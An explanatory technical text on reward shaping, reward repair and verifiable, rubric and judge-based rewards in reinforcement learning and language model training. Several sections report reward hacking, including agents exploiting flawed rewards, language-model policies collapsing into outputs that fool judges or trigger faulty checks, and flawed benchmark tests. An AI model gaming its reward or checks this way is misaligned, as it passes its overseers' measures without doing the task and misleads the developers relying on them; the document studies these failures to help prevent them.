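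A learned potential can therefore be very inaccurate without changing the goal. Its accuracy affects only how quickly the agent learns. Ideally, Φ would equal the return the best policy can still collect from each situation. The best action would then earn 0 on average and every worse action less than 0, so the agent could tell them apart without looking ahead. A poor potential can still waste a lot of training, and the guarantee doesn't help an agent that stops learning before it finds the best policy. The cancellation also requires Φ to stay fixed, so a program that keeps relearning it during training has to account for the changes.

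### Human feedback in Bowling and Skiing

Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, used human feedback to shape sparse rewards in two Atari games. In Bowling, the reward for knocking down all the pins arrives only at the end of the next turn, so it is hard for an agent to work out which throw earned it. Instead of comparing clips, a person watched replays and marked individual actions and situations as good or bad, or said they weren't sure. A neural network learned to predict these labels, and the agent trained on

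$$r = r_{\text{game}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{action}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{situation}}$$

The action bonus is 1 when the agent takes the action that the network rates highest, and the situation bonus is 1 when the network predicts that the next situation is good. Ten parts of the network, each trained on a different sample of the labels, make each prediction separately. If their predictions differ too much, the agent gets no bonus. This rule discarded about 3% of the predictions about actions and 15% of those about situations.

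In Bowling, the agent averaged 187 points over five runs, each with new human feedback. This was 21% more than a human expert scored and far more than the 70.5 of a standard algorithm trained on the game score alone. In Skiing, the agent matched the expert and did better than a policy that chose actions using only the feedback network, so the game's own reward evidently helped. The evidence that it helped is weaker for Bowling, where an earlier method called Deep TAMER averaged about 180 with human ratings and no game score.

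FRESH adds ordinary bonuses, so the potential-based guarantee doesn't cover it. The bonuses can reach 0.3 per step, and the usual clipping for Atari limits each game reward to 1, so four steps of approved behaviour can outweigh the largest reward in the game. Xiao and colleagues found that the agent could get stuck repeating itself early in training, when the labels weren't yet varied enough, so they added a penalty whenever the screen barely changed. They point out that potential-based shaping would prevent such cycles and suggest converting the network's output into that form. This may take some work, because the standard potential scores only situations, and in Bowling, labels for situations alone didn't teach the agent to play well, while labels for actions alone did nearly as well as both together.

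### A reward that leaves something out

If the existing reward omits a concern, a developer can learn a human reward from comparisons and add it with a weight λ:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{human}}$$

The weight λ sets how much a point of human reward counts relative to a point of environment reward. Suppose a short route gets 10 from the environment and 0 from the human reward, while a more cautious route gets 9 and 4. The robot takes the cautious route when λ is above 0.25, because 9 + 4λ is then more than 10. The weight also limits the effect of errors in the human reward. If that reward is wrong by at most 1 point per step, the combined reward is wrong by at most λ per step.

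A reward model can rank pairs accurately and still have the wrong scale for adding to an environment reward. Multiplying the human reward by ten leaves every ranking unchanged, but it has the same effect on the robot as multiplying the human reward's weight, λ, by ten. The comparisons don't determine how large the human reward should be relative to the environment reward, so somebody has to choose λ.

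A further complication is that people usually judge the whole behaviour, including the part that the environment already rewards. If the intended reward is $r_{\text{env}} + g$, where $g$ is the missing part, and the human reward recovers all of it on the same scale, the total becomes

$$(1+\lambda)\,r_{\text{env}} + \lambda g$$

At λ = 0.2, the missing part then counts for only a sixth as much, relative to the rest, as it should.

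Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a weighted sum of the environment reward and a learned human reward on a simulated off-road robot. The environment reward covered reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, and already included some penalty for getting close to obstacles. People answered 350 queries about pairs of routes and ticked reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers trained the human reward in four ways. One version learned from the comparisons alone. Others also learned to predict the reasons, or were penalized for rewards that were large or changed abruptly from one step to the next. The last column of the table comes from a blind test with three annotators.

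| Human reward trained on | Success at λ = 0.1 | Success at λ = 0.2 | Annotators' preference rate at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons, with smoothing penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons and reasons, with smoothing penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

In a separate test, training on the environment reward alone gave a success rate of 67.5%, so a human reward learned only from comparisons seems to have added nothing. Nayak and colleagues explain that comparisons constrain only the order of whole clips. This leaves the rewards for individual steps largely open, and the policy trains on those step rewards. The smoothing penalty constrains them further without extra labels. The tests used only four scenes, so differences of a few points mean little, but the best weight clearly depended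 on how the human reward was trained.

A developer can also use repeated complaints to set the strength of the correction. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called ITERS. In one example, an agent on a grid gets +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for each step forward, but no penalty for turning on the spot. The penalties for walking to a goal several steps away exceed the reward for reaching it, so the agent keeps turning.

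ITERS pauses training at intervals and shows the user the episodes that score highest under the current reward, where exploits are most likely to appear. The user marks a bad stretch and explains what is wrong by pointing to a feature, an action or a simple rule, such as "more than five orders in a week". ITERS then makes many copies of the stretch, keeping the part the user named and randomising the rest. A network trained on these copies predicts how often the user has marked a given kind of behaviour, and ITERS subtracts a proportional penalty from the reward. If the first penalty is too small to stop the behaviour, the user marks it again and the penalty grows. Gajcin and colleagues report that this corrected faulty rewards in three environments, with a program simulating the user.

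### Repairing a reward that agents exploit

Whether an omission from a reward is harmful can depend on how hard the agent optimises that reward. A pandemic-policy reward that ignores the political damage lockdowns cause may be adequate for choosing between two moderate plans, but the policy that maximises it keeps restrictions high even when infections are low. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studied this case and three others.

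| Task | Starting reward | Behaviour that maximises it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules | Health and the economy, without political cost | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Low cost of treatment | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Driving some of the cars on a motorway | High average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so other cars can't join |
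| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Tomatoes that look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered |

Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the starting reward and learns a correction $g$ for each step:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

This form can represent any reward function, since any reward function equals the starting one plus some correction. Learning the correction takes fewer labels than learning the whole reward if the correction is simpler. In the traffic task, for example, the correction mainly has to lower the reward for blocking the ramp.

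PBRR also needs a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the uncorrected starting reward.
2. Record a number of episodes from this policy and the same number from the reference policy.
3. Ask for a comparison of every episode in one group with every episode in the other.
4. Fit a new correction to all the comparisons collected so far.

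The reference policy gives labellers something to compare with the exploit. If every episode shows cars blocking the ramp, the labellers' comparisons provide little information about what the cars should do instead.

### The three parts of the loss

Suppose the starting reward gives 8 points to an episode with a blocked ramp and 5 to an episode from the reference policy, but the labeller prefers the reference episode. For the model to predict this choice with 88% probability, the reference episode has to lead by 2 points, so the correction has to change the difference between them by 5. The usual cross-entropy loss is the same whether the correction raises the reference episode's reward by 5, lowers the other's by 5, or splits the change between them.

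Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms to settle this. Writing $g(\tau)$ for the total discounted correction over an episode τ, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r_{\text{proxy}}+g) + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ makes the corrected reward fit the comparisons. The $\lambda_1$ term applies to pairs that the starting reward already ranks correctly, and keeps the correction near zero for both episodes. The $\lambda_2$ term applies to pairs that it ranks wrongly, and keeps the correction near zero only for the preferred episode, which favors fitting the pair by lowering the rejected episode's reward. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the comparisons can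 eventually outweigh these two terms.

Lowering the bad episode's reward suits starting rewards that are too high, which the researchers say is the problem in most known examples of reward hacking. It also keeps the agent exploring. In the tomato task, the reference policy waters only three tomatoes. With cross-entropy alone, the correction gave high rewards to the reference policy's route, so the agent copied it and never tried the other side of the grid. Dropping both extra terms made performance lower and less stable on all four tasks.

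A small example shows when this works. A robot can take routes A, B or C, and the reference policy always takes route R.

| Route | Starting reward | True reward, first case | True reward, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| R | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The robot starts with A. People prefer R to A, so PBRR lowers A's reward below R's, and the robot moves to B. In the first case, B is the best route, and a single comparison was enough to find it. In the second case, the robot also moves to B, which both people and the starting reward rank above R. The loss now discourages any further correction, so the robot never tries C.

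The correction can therefore work even if the reward remains inaccurate almost everywhere, as long as the exploit is removed and the behaviour that then scores highest is good. Overall accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs would be a poor measure of whether the correction works.

Two theorems offer some support, under assumptions that the experiments don't meet. The first bounds how much performance the agent loses while learning, but it applies to a version of PBRR that sometimes explores with other pairs of policies. The main experiments did not use this version because it is impractical for complex rewards. The second guarantees that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. It requires noiseless labels based on regret and a reward that fits all of them, but the labels in the experiments were noisy and based on return. This guarantee is also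 modest if the reference policy is poor.

### Results on four simulated tasks

A simulated labeller compared episodes by their hidden true return, with Bradley-Terry noise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with learning a reward from scratch, giving both methods episodes from the reference policy. They also tried leaving the starting reward alone and penalising the policy for straying from the reference policy. This did worse than PBRR, presumably because the reference policies weren't good enough, so a penalty strong enough to stop the agent exploiting the reward also tied it to mediocre behaviour.

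After two rounds of labels, PBRR performed much better than every alternative on three of the four tasks and tied with learning from scratch on the fourth, traffic control. By the end of the experiments, it matched or beat every alternative on all four. With nine runs per method, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except traffic control. That is a lenient standard because each round gives another chance to meet it, but no alternative was significantly better than PBRR after the first round of labels.

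Learning a reward from scratch often caught up eventually, but its performance rose and fell as labels accumulated, so a developer who couldn't see the true reward would not know at which round to stop. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato task, the learned reward function rewarded the agent for standing on a tomato's square, while the true one rewards only the first visit, when the agent waters the plant. Both functions fitted the labels because episodes with more visits to tomatoes had always been better in the comparisons. With the learned reward, the agent stayed on one tomato.

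PBRR used a lot of labels, with 361 comparisons per round for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for lockdowns. If each comparison took five seconds, as it did when people judged two-second clips, one round for lockdowns would take almost nine hours, and judging a whole pandemic takes longer. However, those 6,241 pairs involve only 158 different episodes, so asking people to rate or rank the episodes could take much less time. Nobody has yet tried this with human labellers. In the tomato task, PBRR coped with slightly noisier labels but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

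The researchers also relied on the true reward to choose settings such as network size, because the comparisons they used included episodes from a policy trained on it. They did this both for learning from scratch and for learning corrections, so it didn't necessarily favour PBRR, but a real user could not do it.

### When training continues after the repair

A repaired reward is more useful if it can train new policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained from scratch with new random seeds and found that the repaired rewards still produced nearly optimal policies for traffic, lockdowns and insulin. When they trained for longer than they had during the repair, performance improved for lockdowns and held steady for traffic, but eventually got worse for insulin.

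The cause may be the same as for the frozen reward models in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, since a policy that trains for longer can find exploits that never appeared in a comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training for the same amount afterwards as during the repair.

### Starting rewards that point towards the goal

*Residual Reward Models* also adds a learned correction, called the *residual*, to a starting reward, but for robot tasks in which the starting reward is already roughly correct. The starting reward might be the distance between a robot's hand and a button, code written by the language model GPT-5, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. The residual takes the starting reward's value as one of its inputs and can add or subtract at most 1 point per step. If the starting reward varies much more than that, the program scales it down, since the residual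 could not otherwise correct it.

This method and PBRR train the sum of the existing reward and a learned residual to predict people's choices, so they don't count the existing reward twice, as a weighted sum can. The residual only has to account for what the existing reward gets wrong. On two robot-arm tasks, agents trained on the existing rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents trained with the residual added reached 100%.

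A sensible starting reward also made wrong labels less harmful. When 10% of the simulated labels for a button-pressing task were wrong, a standard method succeeded 16% of the time, and the same method with a hand-written starting reward succeeded 99% of the time. With 15% wrong labels, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%. In another test, policies trained in simulation controlled a real robot arm. After 800,000 training steps with a starting reward, the arm picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts, while PEBBLE, the method without a starting reward, never succeeded.

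Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got much worse results when they tried this approach on their own tasks with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. In the tomato task, the starting reward sent the agent straight to the sprinkler. The method compares the agent's own episodes, and the better ones happened to include a few tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward for those squares, so the agent returned to the same area and the next comparisons covered it again. The researchers suspect that the method had worked on robots because following the starting reward brings the arm closer to the real goal. The limit on the size of the correction might also have contributed, though they did not test this.

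### When the extra knowledge is missing or misleading

The tomato task shows how a bad starting reward can mislead exploration, and labels make this worse if they come only from the places that reward leads to. But even a reversed starting reward can be corrected. *Residual Reward Models* reversed the sign of a hand-written reward for a robot arm, and the arm still learned the task perfectly. The residual learned that preferred behaviour went with low values of the starting reward, and cancelled that reward out. An error is relatively easy to correct when the comparisons keep contradicting it. It is harder to correct when every episode contains the same mistake, because no comparison then shows what the agent is missing.

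Starting rewards with no information about the task gave mixed results. PBRR failed on the tomato task when the starting reward was an untrained neural network, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend learning from scratch in that situation. The robot arm in *Residual Reward Models* did well even with random values as its starting reward. This may be because an untrained network consistently gives higher reward to some arbitrary behaviour, whereas random values average out if they are drawn afresh at each step.

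PBRR performed about as well when the researchers replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one, so a developer doesn't need demonstrations or a working controller. A random policy can still provide a contrast with an exploit, but the guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy is then almost worthless. For tasks such as giving insulin or driving a car, the random policy would also have to run in a simulator, because using it on real patients or roads would be unsafe.

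## Checkable answers and judged answers in language model training

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on automatic checks of its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the training recipe for the Tulu 3 models.

### One mathematics problem and one program

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes how it trained a reasoning model, includes a competition problem about $n$ positive numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that add up to 17. The problem concerns the smallest possible value of

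$$\sum_{k=1}^n \sqrt{(2k-1)^2+a_k^2}$$

and asks which $n$ makes this value a whole number. The smallest value works out as $\sqrt{n^4+289}$, which is 145 when $n$ is 12, so the answer is 12.

A program can grade this problem using only the correct answer, 12. The policy has to put its final answer in a box, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the box contains 12 and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't check the derivation, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct solution.

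DeepSeek trained with GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question, here 16, and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the question adds nothing to the update. A policy therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves, even if the check is always correct, just as it learns slowly from an accurate reward model when the reward variance is low.

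For programming problems, tests replace the answer key. Another example in *DeepSeek-R1* gives a word and a number $k$. The task is to count the stretches of the word in which every letter present occurs exactly $k$ times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. For "igigee" and 2, the answer is 3. The policy writes a program, and the checker runs it on hidden inputs with a time limit. Many contest websites keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate inputs. The team discarded any test that a known correct solution failed and kept those that caught known wrong solutions.

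Writing an answer key or a set of tests takes work, but the same check can then grade any number of responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million responses, 512 at each of 10,400 steps. A person grading one response a minute would need almost 89,000 hours. A preference reward model can also score millions of responses, but it extrapolates from the pairs it trained on, while the check compares each response with the correct answer.

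Reward models tend to overrate features such as length or confident detail, while checks are more likely to reject a right answer in an unexpected form or accept a faulty program because no test covers the fault. Checks also apply to far fewer tasks than reward models, which can score anything that people can compare. DeepSeek, for example, left proofs out of its mathematics data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

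### How DeepSeek combined the two

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on only two rewards, weighted equally: one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning, including those that score individual steps, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

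However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team first added supervised training on readable examples. They also rewarded the policy for the share of words in the intended language. This language reward slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because people prefer readable output. The developers could write this preference as a formula, so they didn't need comparisons.

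DeepSeek ran the last stage of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the final 400. It found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming contests.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, provided the helpfulness labels. It judged each pair of responses four times, with the order randomised, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. To reduce bias towards length, the team kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar across the dataset. A separate safety model learned from responses labelled safe or unsafe.

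The table shows four results before and after the last stage. In the first two tests, a language model compares answers to open-ended prompts.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 97.3 |

The large gains on open-ended prompts suggest that a short period of preference training can improve answers considerably. They may overstate the benefit to people, because DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format for judges. Votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena provide some human evidence, placing DeepSeek-R1 joint first in the style-adjusted ranking a week after its release. Neither result isolates the effect of the last 400 steps.

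### Mixtures in 2026

Later technical reports describe more kinds of reward. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, reward models that output a score, and *generative reward models*, which are language models that write an evaluation. The report describes rules as precise but limited to what a rule can express, and generative reward models as harder to exploit but less consistent. The developers also teach the model style using high-quality answers written by people.

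*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses different rewards for different tasks. Rules check logic, code and instruction following, while a language model checks answers in science and mathematics. In a test over 450 training steps, this model-based check gave results 2.0% better on average than a standard rule-based one. For tasks without a right answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and penalises excessive length. It learns from preference pairs, with a loss similar to an ordinary reward model's.

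*AgentOmnia* (2026) evaluates each output with a rule, a rubric or both. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a language model applies. If a rule fails to run, a language model judges the output instead.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the average is multiplied by 5 to give a score of up to 25. For some of the data, a program also gives 25 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The developers combine the judge's and program's scores at a ratio of 9 to 1. If those numbers are weights, a prediction with an average rating of 4 scores 20.5 when it passes the program's check and 18 when it fails. Failing the check lowers the score only about as much as losing half a point in the average rating, but the developers credit the check with limiting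 reward hacking.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now trains a specialist model for each domain with that domain's rewards, instead of mixing the rewards in one final stage. A single model then learns from the specialists by *on-policy distillation*, in which it writes its own responses and the specialists' predictions guide the training.

### Checks that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

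SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of a bug, and its fix has to pass hidden tests. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to filter out those with unfair tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that serious flaws remained in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so correct fixes without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For one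 problem, the tests covered three separate issues that the original fix had addressed, but the description mentioned only one.

The audit selected problems that a model had trouble with, so the flawed share of the whole benchmark is probably lower than the share among the audited problems. The audit found 82 flawed problems and did not check the rest of the benchmark, so at least 16% of the 500 problems are flawed.

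Overly narrow tests can also favour a model that has memorised the original fix. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that the developers had added it around that version.

The same benchmark also accepts wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled problems. These figures come from a benchmark, so they don't show how faulty tests affect training. But DeepSeek's training data included 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub with unit tests, and tests of this kind could have similar faults.

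Checks on mathematics answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In studies that Gupta and Joshi summarise, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checks accepted were correct, but the checks rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on the checker's settings. One audit rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, and four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

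### Training on faulty checks

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat a check as a noisy signal with two error rates. The *false positive rate* $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the *false negative rate* $\rho^-$ is the share of right answers it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong answer by

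$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Suppose a check accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap, $J$, is 0.7. Training still favours right answers, but more slowly than it would with an error-free check. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about whether an answer is right, and below 0 it favours wrong answers.

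Experiments broadly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. At 50%, it learned nothing. Such results support the claim of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The tolerance depends on the model, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

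Errors in a check do far more damage when a policy can learn to trigger them. In experiments described by Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues trained policies on arithmetic problems with a check that wrongly rewarded particular words. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When it was "Certainly" at the start of a response, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy already used the word and how much extra reward the word earned. Policies did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

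Policies also find such triggers without anyone planting them. In another study in the survey, a language model judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into only the words "Thought Process:". A check can therefore make few errors on ordinary responses and still be disastrous to train on. Overoptimisation creates the same problem for preference reward models. Improving a check's accuracy may also help less than expected. xVerify, a model-based checker, was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, but as a training reward it improved results by only 0.8 points.

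Policies do not always learn to exploit a flaw in the reward. When policies were trained on programming tests that let some wrong solutions through, the training reward rose by about 8 points but accuracy on stricter tests hardly changed. But the share of reward from wrong programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the policies had apparently not learned to exploit the weak tests.

Developers can correct for random errors if they know the error rates. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections, one of which needs only the false negative rate. To estimate it during training, they use a small language model to recheck some of the rejected answers. Both corrections improved results with artificial and real errors. With real checks, the gain was a modest 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward, according to Gupta and Joshi. They also point out that nobody has tested either correction against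 errors that a policy can trigger.

Another weakness of the evidence is that 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve for reasons unrelated to the reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another is that the training algorithm strengthens behaviors the model already had. Either way, good results on an old benchmark are weak evidence that a faulty check is harmless.

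### Rubrics scored by a language model

Many tasks have no single right answer but do have requirements that a response can meet or miss. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own checklist, a language model decides which items a response satisfies, and the policy trains on the result. With a weight $w_j$ for each item, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

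$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for naming the signs that need urgent care, 3 for taking the child's age into account and 2 for plain language. A response that names the signs in plain language but ignores the child's age earns 7 out of 10. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies this method to feedback on essays. It presents the method as a compromise between verifiable rewards, which are too coarse for such tasks, and preferences, which are subjective and may lead to reward hacking.

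*Autorubric* (2026) tested the method on a small scale. It used 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with an average of about seven criteria written by experts. Gemini 3 Flash scored the responses of a policy with 4 billion parameters, at a cost of about $12 for 50 training steps. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. This was not simple overoptimisation, because the score that fell was the one used in training.

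Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a checklist method that was compared directly with preference reward models. The judge that applied the checklists was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better policies. As in other cases, the reward with higher accuracy on preference pairs was not the better one for training. The checklists may have worked better because they list what the prompt asks for, so a response can't make up for a missing requirement with a pleasing style.

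Rubrics work well alongside checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study in which using checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. The survey also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss.

A policy can still exploit a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes. The judge may credit a response with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet, or the criteria may leave out something that matters. A better judge helps only with the first. In medical training runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge got wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other models compared the responses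 without a rubric, they preferred those of the original, untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts.

### Judges that reason first

A generative reward model can write a critique of two responses before giving its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training usually supervises only the verdict. A model that picks the right response for a bad reason therefore still gets full credit, much as a policy does when it guesses the right answer to a math problem. For example, the reward model might choose the better of two programs because it has more comments, and this reason will fail on other pairs.

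*EnGRICH* (2026) tries to fix this with human-written critiques. It learns criteria from a limited number of these critiques and applies the criteria to pairs that have only a verdict. It measures the problem by counting how many of the judge's correct verdicts come with a critique that largely disagrees with the human one. The method improved both the critiques and the verdicts.

Judges that reason can still be fooled. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size tested. Policies trained with reasoning judges fooled both those judges and the stronger model used as the gold standard, which gave them high scores. Their win rate on a creative writing test reached 89.6%.

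### Where people still decide

Each of these methods needs some human judgement, though often less than comparing responses throughout training. Experts wrote the criteria for *Autorubric*'s prompts. Someone also has to set the weights, which in the fever example determine how much plain language matters relative to medical completeness. Language models can write rubrics, but they do worse without a good reference answer to work from. In one study, rubrics written without reference answers led to a score of 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them.

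Comparisons are also used to train the judges. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both when the verdict matches a recorded preference. The rubrics are easier to read than a single score, but training still selects them for how well they predict preferences. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the median rating from several leading language models for its labels. This reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes, but not of mistakes the models share.

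Tone, general helpfulness and open-ended writing depend most on preferences. A program can check that a condolence letter is under 200 words and in the right language, and a rubric can require it to mention the person who died, but readers have to judge whether it sounds sincere. DeepSeek names writing as a task where a dependable reward is hard to build. For tasks without a reliable signal, it relied on supervised examples made with human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

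Accuracy also means something different for these tasks, where it measures a reward model's agreement with whoever supplied the labels. For DeepSeek's helpfulness model, that was DeepSeek-V3. If a check rejects "12.0" as the answer to the competition problem, anyone who does the mathematics can show that the check is wrong. But when a reward model gives the less popular of two letters the higher score, there is no separate answer to show whether most of the labellers were right.
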